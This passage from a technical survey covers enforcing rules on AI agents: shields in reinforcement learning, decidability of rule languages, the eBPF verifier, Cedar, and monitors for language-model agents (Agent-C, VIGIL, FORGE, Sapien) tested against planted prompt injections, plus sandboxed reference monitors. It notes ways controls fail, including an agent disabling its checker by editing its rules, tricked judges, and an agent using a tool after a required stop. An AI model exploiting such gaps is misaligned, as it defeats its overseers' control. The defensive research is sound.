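The payments monitor resembles a post-shield that always replaces a forbidden action with doing nothing. For the tank, doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. At level 1 with the valve closed and free, the level may fall to 0 unless the valve opens, so the tank's post-shield must be able to open it.

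A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Koenighofer and colleagues point out that several common algorithms have versions that do. The agent still makes the final choice, so it can pick the safe action with the highest expected reward. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and doesn't take the shield into account.

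Replacing actions can confuse a learning agent, though. If the agent chooses action b and the shield carries out action c instead, the reward that follows belongs to c. The designer then has to decide what the agent should learn about b. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- The agent receives a penalty for b. It learns to avoid b without ever experiencing the harm, although the finished agent may still choose b sometimes.
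- The agent receives the same reward for b as for c. It then has no reason to avoid b, because the shield always turns b into something safe.

In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. To reduce arbitrary replacements, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

Learning algorithms proven to reach an optimal policy in an ordinary environment still do so with either kind of shield, because the shield and the environment together behave like another environment of the same type. This requires that the shield's corrections follow a fixed pattern and, in general, that the agent can observe the shield's state. In the tank example, the agent must know whether the valve is held.

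### The first experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues, who presented their paper at the AAAI conference in 2018, tested shields on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | don't hit walls, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | only agents without a shield received negative rewards |
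| Robot on a 15×9 grid | don't hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | only agents without a shield received negative rewards |
| Car driving around a block | don't hit a wall | 2 seconds | the shielded car never crashed, while the other still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but don't surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | not given | no violations with the shield, and about the same score |
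| 100-litre water tank | keep the level legal and each new setting for three seconds | less than a second | shielded agents found the best policy much sooner |

The shields had little information about most of these tasks. The car could be anywhere in a 480-by-480-pixel area, but its shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall.

Shielded agents also often learned faster. On the larger grid, however, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for the ones the post-shield rejected. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route.

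These conditions favoured shields. The models of the two grids were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from the screen image. The experiments show that a small shield can control a complicated learner, including a neural network, when someone supplies a correct model and reliable measurements.

### Shields that accept a small risk

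A shield that must guard against every possible outcome may block almost every action. If a drone's motor can fail at any moment, every flight might end in a crash, so the winning region for "never crash" contains only states in which the drone is on the ground. A probabilistic shield instead limits the chance of a violation.

The environment model then has to be a Markov decision process, which gives a probability for each outcome of each action. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from state s if all its later choices are as safe as possible. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average of V over the states that may follow:

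risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next.

Suppose an open valve in the small tank raises the level by 2 in 10% of steps and by 1 in the rest. Opening the valve at level 2 leads to level 4 with probability 0.1, and from there the held valve raises the level to 6 with probability 0.1, so the risk of overflow is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Opening it at level 3 leads to level 4 with probability 0.9 and to level 5, where an overflow is certain, with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19%. The ordinary shield forbids both actions, but a shield that permits risks of up to 1% forbids only opening the valve at level 3.

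Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield permits action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. It always allows at least one action, even in states where every action is dangerous. If one action has no risk, as at level 2 of the tank, the shield blocks every action with any risk, unless δ = 0.

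Jansen and colleagues tested this shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and tries to avoid ghosts. A complete model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may be present or already eaten. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduces this to about 10¹² states. To make the calculation feasible, they looked only ten steps ahead, calculated the risk from each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. They estimated how the ghosts move from observations in smaller mazes. The table shows the results for the first 300 games of training.

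| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in all four mazes, but in the larger ones it could not prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player, because looking ten steps ahead is not enough to predict this. A second experiment, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielded only the crossings near the exit, where most of the traffic was. The share of successful runs rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight.

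A longer horizon takes more computation. Koenighofer and colleagues also point out that over unlimited time, even an event with a tiny probability at each step is almost certain to happen, so nearly every action would look unacceptable. They suggest a horizon that matches the task, such as the length of a mission. In their example, a drone delivers a package in a simulated city where the wind may push it off course, and the shield has a horizon of 20 steps. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around the buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it learned faster than with no shield or with a threshold of zero.

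### Limiting the total risk

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. The agent in the tank example may open the valve at level 2 repeatedly, at a risk of 1% each time. After 100 such openings, the probability of at least one overflow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each risk calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield does not enforce this.

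Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. A simple version of their example involves a robot and a coin toss that sends it to the left or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain harm. The rule is that the probability of harm must not exceed 50%. Compare three robots:

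- Robot A takes the harmful door only in the left room. Its probability of harm is 50%, so it complies.
- Robot B takes the harmful door only in the right room, so it also complies.
- Robot C takes the harmful door in both rooms. Its probability of harm is 100%.

Blocking the harmful door in the left room interferes with robot A, blocking the one in the right room interferes with robot B, and blocking neither fails to stop robot C. Robots A and C behave identically in the left room, and the shield cannot observe what either would have done in the right room. Like the rules about information flow, a limit on total probability applies to all of an agent's possible runs together, but a shield observes only one run. Heck and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0, the ordinary shield works perfectly.

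A designer therefore has to give up one of two guarantees. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield cannot observe it. It never interferes with a compliant agent, but it lets robot C through both harmful doors. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst and blocks both doors. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted only the same actions as an ordinary shield.

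Heck and colleagues recommend a compromise that permits one of the two harmful doors and blocks the other. Their algorithm starts by permitting only the safest actions and then goes through a log of choices the agent has tried to make. It also permits each of these choices if the total probability of harm would stay within the limit even for the worst agent that the shield would then allow. This guarantees safety and blocks less than the pessimistic shield, but it may need a very large log.

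The algorithm must add new permissions only between runs. If it could add them during a run, the shield would permit the harmful door in whichever room the coin sent robot C to. Each decision would look safe, but robot C would always come to harm.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also guarantee a limit on the total probability. They add information to the states of the Markov decision process and restrict the agent's actions in this larger model. The guarantee covers training and later use, provided the designer knows the parts of the model that matter for safety. Earlier methods with strict guarantees often relied on linear programming, which limited the size of the problems they could handle.

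### When the shield cannot observe the whole state

All the shields so far have complete information about the current state. Suppose the gauge in the small tank gives the same reading for levels 1 and 2, and the valve is closed and free. The only safe action is to open the valve at level 1 and to leave it closed at level 2, so no action is safe at both levels.

The agent can't avoid this situation. It has to close the valve at some point, because an open valve raises the level at every step. Once the valve is closed and free, opening it is unsafe at every level from 5 down to 2, so the environment can let the level sink to 2. In the next step, the level may fall to 1, and the gauge does not show whether it has. No shield exists for the tank with this gauge, although 17 states are safe for an agent that can read the level exactly.

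In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compute shields for such cases. Their shield tracks the belief support, the set of states the environment might currently be in. After each action, it lists every state that could follow and removes those that the new observation rules out. The algorithm for finding the winning region is similar to the one above but works with these sets instead of single states. An action is safe only if every set that might result is in the winning region.

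A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is over a million for the 20 legal states of the tank. Carr and colleagues note that deciding whether a safe strategy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for this problem takes exponential time on some inputs. Unlike the similar limits for PSPACE, this does not depend on an unproved conjecture. The method doesn't require probabilities, however. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the model just has to include every transition that can really happen.

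They tested the method on six tasks in which an agent moves around a grid with limited vision or uncertain movement. In one, it has to escape a faster robot that it can see only at close range. The models were small, with 270 states in one task and 4,232 in another, and computing each shield took a few minutes at most. The table shows the average number of violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 training episodes, with at most one per episode.

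| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent can learn much of what a shield enforces, especially if the shield is removed gradually, but it still occasionally breaks the rule. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield only where a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

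Avoiding harm is not enough to complete the task. In the escape task, an agent acting at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. The shield blocks dead ends from which the agent could no longer reach the exit, but it does not guide the agent toward the exit.

### A software library for shields

For a long time, few researchers in reinforcement learning used shields, because doing so required expertise in formal verification and a lot of custom programming. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library called tempestpy that works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user supplies three things:

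- a model of the environment, written in a language called PRISM
- a description of the unsafe states, with a time limit if needed, such as "within 15 steps"
- the highest acceptable risk for an action, such as 5%

The library calculates the risk of every action in every state before training begins. It can then act as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky ones. For a post-shield, the user chooses how to replace unsafe actions, for example with braking or the agent's highest-rated safe action. The user also has to write a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model.

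Pranger and Könighofer say the resulting shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. This is true of each action individually, when a sufficiently safe action exists. The total risk over repeated actions can still exceed the threshold, as it does when the tank's agent keeps opening the valve at level 2.

Writing the model is now the hardest part for users. To make this easier to learn, Pranger and Könighofer created MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds that generate their own PRISM models. They tested shields in two of them, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents rarely fell into the lava and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in.

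In the second world, the agent had to avoid an opponent on patrol. The shield allowed no risk, even if the opponent always made the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably. Since each model came from the same definition as its grid world, these tests show how well the shields work when the model is correct.

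The library stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states with compact formulas.

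## Rule languages and restricted programs that can be analysed

To compute a shield, an algorithm has to search all the states that a rule's automaton can reach. A monitor only has to store the current state and work out the next one, so it can run many rules whose states no algorithm can search completely.

A search is also useful for rules that need no shield, because it can reveal mistakes in the rules themselves. Suppose a company gives its payments assistant two rules:

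- Never transfer money to anyone the assistant has not yet emailed.
- Never email anyone the assistant has not yet paid.

One rule gives recipients advance notice and the other prevents unwanted email, but together they block every transfer and every email. A monitor would enforce both correctly without revealing that they conflict. An author can also write a rule that never blocks anything, such as one that names a command that doesn't exist. According to Ray, the basic check for any tool that inspects rules is whether a rule can ever fire.

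### From finite memory to two counters

Checking for either mistake means checking reachability, which is whether some sequence of actions takes a machine from its starting state to a given state. How hard this is to decide depends on the machine's memory.

An algorithm can find every reachable state of a finite-state machine by following each transition once. For a single recipient, the two rules above need two states each, so there are four combinations. In the starting state, one rule blocks the transfer and the other blocks the email, so the algorithm finds no other state, which shows that the rules conflict. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, but combining rules multiplies the states. Twenty rules with ten states each have up to 10²⁰ combinations, and deciding whether a combined state is reachable is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary list of such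 machines.

A finite-state machine with a stack, like the monitor that undoes actions in reverse order, is called a pushdown automaton. Reachability for such a machine still takes only polynomial time. The algorithm lists the pairs (p, q) for which the machine can get from state p to state q and leave the stack as it was. It starts with the pairs that need no stack operation, and then adds (p, q) in two cases:

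- The list already contains (p, r) and (r, q) for some state r.
- The machine can push a symbol while moving from p to p′, the list contains (p′, q′), and the machine can remove that symbol while moving from q′ to q.

A machine with n states has at most n² pairs, so the list stops growing. The reachable states are those the machine can get to from the start through these pairs and further pushes. The method fails for two rules that each need a stack, because two stacks can hold the tape of a Turing machine, with one stack for each side of the reading head. So no algorithm can decide for every pair of such rules whether they conflict.

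A register automaton stores a fixed number of values, such as names, and checks whether later values equal them. For example, a rule might store the name of the user who logged in and allow only that user to open a file. There are infinitely many possible names, but only the pattern of equal and unequal ones affects the rule. Three stored names have five possible patterns: all equal, all different, or exactly one of the three pairs equal. An algorithm can search these patterns instead of the names, which puts reachability, the problem of deciding whether the automaton can reach a given state, in PSPACE.

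Counters are more troublesome. A single counter that can go up, go down and be compared with zero is no more powerful than a stack, so reachability remains decidable. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two such counters can simulate any Turing machine:

1. Two stacks hold the tape.
2. A number represents each stack, with the stack's symbols as its digits. Pushing a symbol multiplies the number and adds a digit, and removing one divides it. A third counter helps with this arithmetic.
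3. The single number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ represents all three counters a, b and c, and one more counter helps to change it. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles the number by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one counter and adding 2 to the other. If the number is odd, a is zero.

Ray's Theorem 6 turns any two-counter machine M into a rule about two actions, "tick" and "safe". On each tick, the rule's automaton carries out M's next instruction, and reaching M's halt instruction breaks the rule. The action "safe" leads to a state in which everything is permitted from then on, so the rule always permits some trace. A sequence of actions can break the rule if and only if M halts, so no algorithm can decide for every rule of this kind whether it can ever be broken.

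A monitor can still enforce all these rules, because each tick takes at most one addition, subtraction or comparison with zero.

### Why 102 totals are enough

Ray's Theorem 7 describes a restricted fragment of the rule language for which the same question is decidable. Counters in this fragment can only go up, and a rule can compare them only with fixed numbers.

The payments cap shows why these restrictions help. Anna's total could be any whole number, but the rule depends only on whether the total plus the new amount exceeds 100. Amounts are never negative, so once a total is above 100 it stays there. Totals of 101 and 5,000 therefore behave in the same way, and the analysis can replace each total n by

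min(n, C + 1),

where C is the largest number with which the rule compares the total. Here C is 100, which leaves 102 values: the totals from 0 to 100, and 101, which stands for everything larger. The same replacement works for amounts. A transfer of 5,000 counts as 101, so if Anna's total is 60, the new value is min(60 + 101, 101) = 101, which correctly represents 5,060. Every comparison gives the same answer as before, so the analysis is exact.

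The payments monitor never stores the value 101, because it blocks any transfer that would produce it, but the analysis needs this value to find out whether the assistant could propose such a transfer.

The number of recipients can also be unlimited. If some run exceeds the cap for Anna, deleting every action that concerns other people leaves a run that still exceeds it. A run can therefore exceed some recipient's cap if and only if this is possible with a single recipient, so 102 values are enough for any number of people. Without this argument, two recipients would already give 102 × 102 = 10,404 combinations.

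Suppose the author adds a limit of 40 per transfer and allows each recipient at most two transfers. The transfer count needs only four values (0, 1, 2 and "more than 2"), so there are 4 × 102 = 408 combinations to search. None of them breaks the cap while the other limits hold, because the highest possible total is 80. The author can therefore delete the cap without changing what the rules permit. If the author later allows three transfers, the search finds that the run 40, 40, 40 breaks the cap, so the rules need it again.

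In general, the problem is in PSPACE. A cap of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write but allows about a million values, and each additional counter multiplies the number of combinations. An algorithm can follow one path at a time and store only the current combination and the number of steps, so it needs little memory but may take a very long time. The monitor doesn't do this search at runtime. It only looks up one recipient, in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of recipients, and does the addition.

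The fragment covers per-recipient caps, a ban on sending after revocation, login before access, and a fixed set of overall quotas. It excludes other useful rules:

- **Totals that fall.** A refund cannot lower Anna's total. A cap on any period of 24 hours is also excluded, because old payments would have to drop out of the total.
- **Comparisons between totals.** "Ben must never receive more than Anna" is excluded. Such comparisons would bring back falling counters, because a rule could keep one counter for increases and one for decreases, and test for zero by checking whether they are equal.
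- **Conditions that link separate parts of a rule.** A recipient's cap cannot rise after a manager logs in, because the login and the cap belong to different parts.

The rule can cap each recipient's total per calendar day by treating "Anna on 7 October" as a new recipient whose total starts at 0, provided a trusted clock attaches the date to every transfer.

Some excluded rules are still easy to analyse. If refunds can lower a total but the cap of 100 still applies, the total stays between 0 and 100 until a transfer breaks the rule, so 102 values are again enough. The proof of Theorem 6 depends on counters that can grow without limit.

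| Memory besides a finite number of states | Is reachability decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | linear in the size of one machine, PSPACE for a list of machines |
| one stack | yes | polynomial time |
| a fixed number of stored values, compared for equality | yes | PSPACE |
| counters that only rise, with the fragment's other restrictions | yes | PSPACE |
| two unlimited counters that can fall and be compared with zero | no | no algorithm exists |

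### The eBPF verifier in Linux

Restrictions can also make programs easier to analyse. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, which grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter. Engineers use these programs to filter network traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. In Necula and Lee's system, the programmer had to supply a safety proof with each packet filter. With eBPF, a verifier in the kernel tries to establish safety itself when the program is loaded, and rejects the program if it can't.

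The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records what kind of value each register holds and the range it lies in. Suppose a program reads entry i of a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 15. If the program first checks that i is less than 16, the verifier records the range 0 to 15 on that path and accepts the read. Without the check, it rejects the program.

The verifier also limits the program's size and running time. A program can use at most 512 bytes of stack memory, and the verifier stops after examining a million instructions across all paths. Until 2019, it rejected every loop. It now accepts a loop if it can follow every repetition to the end within the million-instruction limit. Like the checker with a limit of 100 steps, it therefore rejects some programs that would eventually halt.

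The verifier rejects a program with a plain loop that counts to two million and stops. It also rejects some short programs because it stores a range for each value but not most relations between values. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the program computes y = 10 − x. The sum x + y is always 10, but the verifier adds the two ranges and gets a range of 0 to 20, so it does not allow the program to read entry x + y of a 16-entry table. Programmers usually get around this by adding a logically unnecessary check.

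The verifier is a large program, and bugs in it have led it to accept unsafe programs. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul used one such bug at the Pwn2Own hacking contest to gain full control of a Linux computer. The verifier miscalculated the ranges of some 32-bit values, so it accepted a program that could read and write kernel memory outside its limits. A bug disclosed in 2023 had a similar effect. The verifier saves time by skipping paths equivalent to ones it has already checked, and it wrongly treated some paths as equivalent.

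These bugs came from errors in the eBPF verifier's code rather than from undecidability, since its method would be sound if implemented correctly. Necula and Lee's design reduces the risk of such bugs because the kernel only checks a finished proof, which takes less code than finding one. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

### Cedar and rules about single requests

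Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon released as open source in 2023, has no loops and no memory. Each rule permits or forbids requests according to who is asking, what they want to do, which resource it concerns, and other details such as an amount. A request goes through if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cedar's algorithm for evaluating requests has a formal proof of correctness.

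Because Cedar is so limited, a tool can translate a set of its rules into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The tool can decide whether the rules refuse every request, whether two sets of rules permit the same requests, and whether a new version permits any request that the old one refused. If the new version does, the solver returns an example of such a request.

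Suppose a payments service keeps Anna's total itself and includes it in each request. The old rule permits a transfer if amount ≤ 100, and the new rule permits it if total + amount ≤ 100. An analysis finds that the new rule, which looks stricter, permits a request that the old rule denies, with a total of −10 and an amount of 105. Adding the condition total ≥ 0 to the new rule fixes this.

The analysis covers one request at a time. It cannot determine whether a series of permitted transfers will exceed 100, because the rules don't describe how one transfer changes the total for the next. If the service failed to update the total, every Cedar decision would still be correct for the request it received. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in access languages generally: they evaluate single requests, whereas many rules for agents concern the order of several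 calls and the values passed between them.

### Rule systems for language-model agents

Four recent systems check rules about earlier calls before an agent's next tool call takes effect.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system with rules about what must come before or after a tool call. In one example, a shop's customer-service agent may look up an order only if it has already found the user's account by email address and that account owns the order. An SMT solver checks each call while the language model is still writing it. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model revise part of it, or write a new call if the model's provider doesn't expose the probabilities that partial revision requires.

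VIGIL offers six forms of rule, including "never A", "A only after B" and "every A needs a later B". A variable can tie two steps to the same object. Li and colleagues use this in a driving system to require that one step validate an estimate of the camera's motion before another step uses it. In a finite trace, "some earlier step" means one of a known list of steps, so the solver checks a finite combination of facts. VIGIL can block a step that lacks a required earlier one, but it can check "every A needs a later B" only when the run ends, since a monitor cannot make an idle agent act.

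FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One of its rules blocks an email to an outside recipient if the email depends on secret data and has been influenced by untrusted text. FORGE traces that influence with a recursive definition, in which an event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event. It stores events as a graph of dependencies, so a rule can follow information from one agent to another even when several agents work at the same time.

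*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules as regular expressions, which describe sequences with operators for order, choice and repetition. A language model writes a new rule for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker might control. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the rule requires the agent to read the list of invoices and then allows one payment to Acme for an amount on that list. Sapien compiles the expression into a finite automaton and stores the results of earlier calls alongside the current state.

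Checking the next call is usually fast. The median decision in FORGE takes less than a millisecond, as do Sapien's checks when they involve no language model. VIGIL's solver takes 0.27 seconds to check a whole trace, after a language model has translated the rule in about 4 seconds. Datalog evaluation over a finite set of facts always terminates, in time polynomial in the number of facts.

Analysing the rules in advance is much harder for two of these languages. Palumbo and colleagues' analysis can search for contradictory or redundant rules, but they say it is not always complete when rules are recursive. No tool could be complete here, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recursive Datalog programs, whether the two always derive the same facts.

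Tiffany and colleagues deliberately gave up this kind of analysis. Languages designed for it allow only simple tests, such as whether two values are equal, whereas Sapien allows any Python function as a test of a call's arguments. A finite automaton still describes the order of calls, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell for every such function whether it will ever return true. A Python test could also run forever, so Sapien loses the guarantee that every check ends.

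### Measured results

The table shows one main result for each system. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks with planted instructions meant to divert the agent, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks in realistic software. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service worker.

| System | Rule language | Effect on violations or attacks | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | what must come before or after a call | Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance on τ-bench rose from 77.4% to 100% | rose from 71.8% to 75.2% |
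| FORGE | Datalog | successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| VIGIL | six temporal forms | caught 69 of 72 violations, with 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs | not measured |
| Sapien | regular expressions with Python tests | ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 65% on Toolathlon | 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks |

The 100% for Agent-C follows from its design, because a call that breaks the formal rules never runs. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because it shows the checks can help an agent rather than just stop it. FORGE similarly raised the success rate on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, a later version of τ-bench, from 74.7% to 81.5%. Both systems return the reason for blocking a call, so the agent can correct the call and try again.

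FORGE's results on AgentDojo show that the choice of rule can greatly affect how many tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues ran two rules on the same engine. One rule forbade every consequential call after the agent had read untrusted text, and the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its arguments came from, and the agent completed 62.5%. Under both rules, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

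The attack figures for FORGE and Sapien are not directly comparable because they measure different things. In FORGE's test, attackers planted instructions that a real model, GPT-4o, often did not follow, so the 0.9% reflects both the model's resistance and the rule. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the rule permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. By this measure, an agent without rules stops no attacks, and a simple list of permitted tools stops 83–87% on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, where the attacks use the same tools as the task, such a list stops only 32%, about half of Sapien's figure.

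VIGIL's test used recorded runs, so it measures detection and not how an agent would respond to being blocked. Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published sets of agent instructions from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one violation, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or older than a certain version. The version check failed, but the agent used the tool anyway.

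### Language models as authors and judges

In all four systems, a language model can translate ordinary sentences into formal rules. The resulting rule is fixed, and a monitor can check calls against it without using the model again. But the translation may be wrong. One instruction in VIGIL's tests restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The translated rule left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

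An example from Kamath and colleagues shows a similar gap. A shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account. The formal condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it would also accept somebody else's gift card. Reachability analysis can't detect such errors because the formal rule is consistent, even though it differs from what the shop wanted.

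When a rule uses a language model as a judge during the run, part of the rule has no formal definition. Agent-C and VIGIL use a solver for every decision. FORGE allows classifiers in its Datalog rules. Sapien includes a function that asks a language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

Sapien limits the effect of the judge's mistakes. The judge receives only the texts it must compare, and its answer can only narrow what the rest of the rule allows. If an attacker tricks the judge into approving a false summary, the agent can still send only one email, and only to the recipient named in the rule.

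This structure also allows a partial analysis in which the analyst assumes that an attacker chooses every judge's answer. Tiffany and colleagues do this in their security tests by counting every judge's answer as "yes", so they can rule out attacks without relying on a judge being right. Of the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien fails to rule out, 82% depend on the meaning of text, which ordinary code can't check.

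### Tests that depend on history

Many agent benchmarks rarely test memory of earlier actions, the feature that separates these languages from checks on single calls. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks each action as the agent proposes it. On AgentDojo, AgentSpec caught 96.7% of violations and VIGIL caught 99.3%. Most AgentDojo violations are visible in a single action, such as a forbidden command, so memory adds little. On the 152 runs that Li and colleagues had selected for their behavioural rules, AgentSpec caught 47% and VIGIL caught 96%.

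VIGIL can still miss a violation if the trace leaves out a step. In one run, the rule required a check of a new archive before the agent deleted the original file. The agent ran a script that both created the archive and deleted the file, so the trace contained only a call to the script. A benchmark has the same problem if its records omit the events that a rule mentions. Testing "no transfer without a manager's approval in the last 24 hours" requires a record, for each run, of who approved what and when.

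One of FORGE's smaller tests includes such approvals. Five cooperating agents use a database of drug labels to assess whether drugs cause particular side effects. Each agent session must get its own approval before reading the labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none, because a blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were still correct, and the runs took about 13% longer on average.

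## Sandboxes and checked actuator commands

FORGE and similar systems can block a call only if it reaches them before it takes effect. Palumbo and colleagues require the software around an agent to ensure that calls do so, and that the facts supplied to the rules correctly describe what happened. An engineer can meet the first requirement by putting the agent in a sandbox with one exit and placing a small checker there.

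### One exit and a small checker

In this design, the payments assistant runs in one compartment and the checker runs in another, which holds the bank password and the running totals. A kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and the processor, keeps the two apart and gives the assistant a single channel, which leads to the checker. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes the same layout, in which untrusted components can reach one another only through a trusted component that may act as a firewall.

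A transfer goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes a command of two bytes, one for the recipient's place in a fixed list and one for the amount.
2. The checker copies the command into its own memory, so that the agent cannot change it after the check.
3. It rejects any command that does not fit the format.
4. It checks the amount against the cap.
5. If the transfer is allowed, the checker updates the total, writes a fresh command from the values it has checked, and sends that to the bank.

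The fresh command matters because two programs may read the same text differently. One might read "1,00" as 1, and another might ignore the comma and read 100.

A rigid format also keeps the checker simple enough to test completely. With one recipient, the checker has 102 states, and an amount byte has 256 possible values, so there are 26,112 cases. A test can try them all in well under a second.

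The transfers obey the cap no matter what program runs in the agent's compartment, provided that the agent can affect the outside world only through the checker, the checker applies the rule correctly, and the bank carries out each command as written. This guarantee depends on the kernel, the checker and the hardware.

### Anderson's three conditions

The design goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to expect that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user is authorised to do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three conditions:

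- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs, whichever program makes the attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equates the third condition, that the mechanism be small, with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

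A commercial operating system of the time, GCOS III, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Attack teams had also broken into it repeatedly. Anderson considered such attacks a poor test, since a team that finds no flaw leaves the system's security unknown. The search for a harmful run has the same limitation, because finding none does not show that the program is safe.

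A language-model agent can disable its checker without breaking in or violating any rule if a permitted command can edit the checker's rules or restart it with different settings. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not cover rules that authorise such actions.

Anderson also noted that a reference monitor relies on reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Hardware faults are now a greater security risk than he believed. He thought they had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. Heiser warns that seL4's guarantees no longer hold if someone can make the hardware malfunction, and gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of others.

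### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only what a kernel must do and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. In 2009 it became the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the proofs establish several properties:

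- **Functional correctness.** The C code does what the kernel's specification describes and nothing more.
- **Integrity, availability and confidentiality.** A program cannot change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation.
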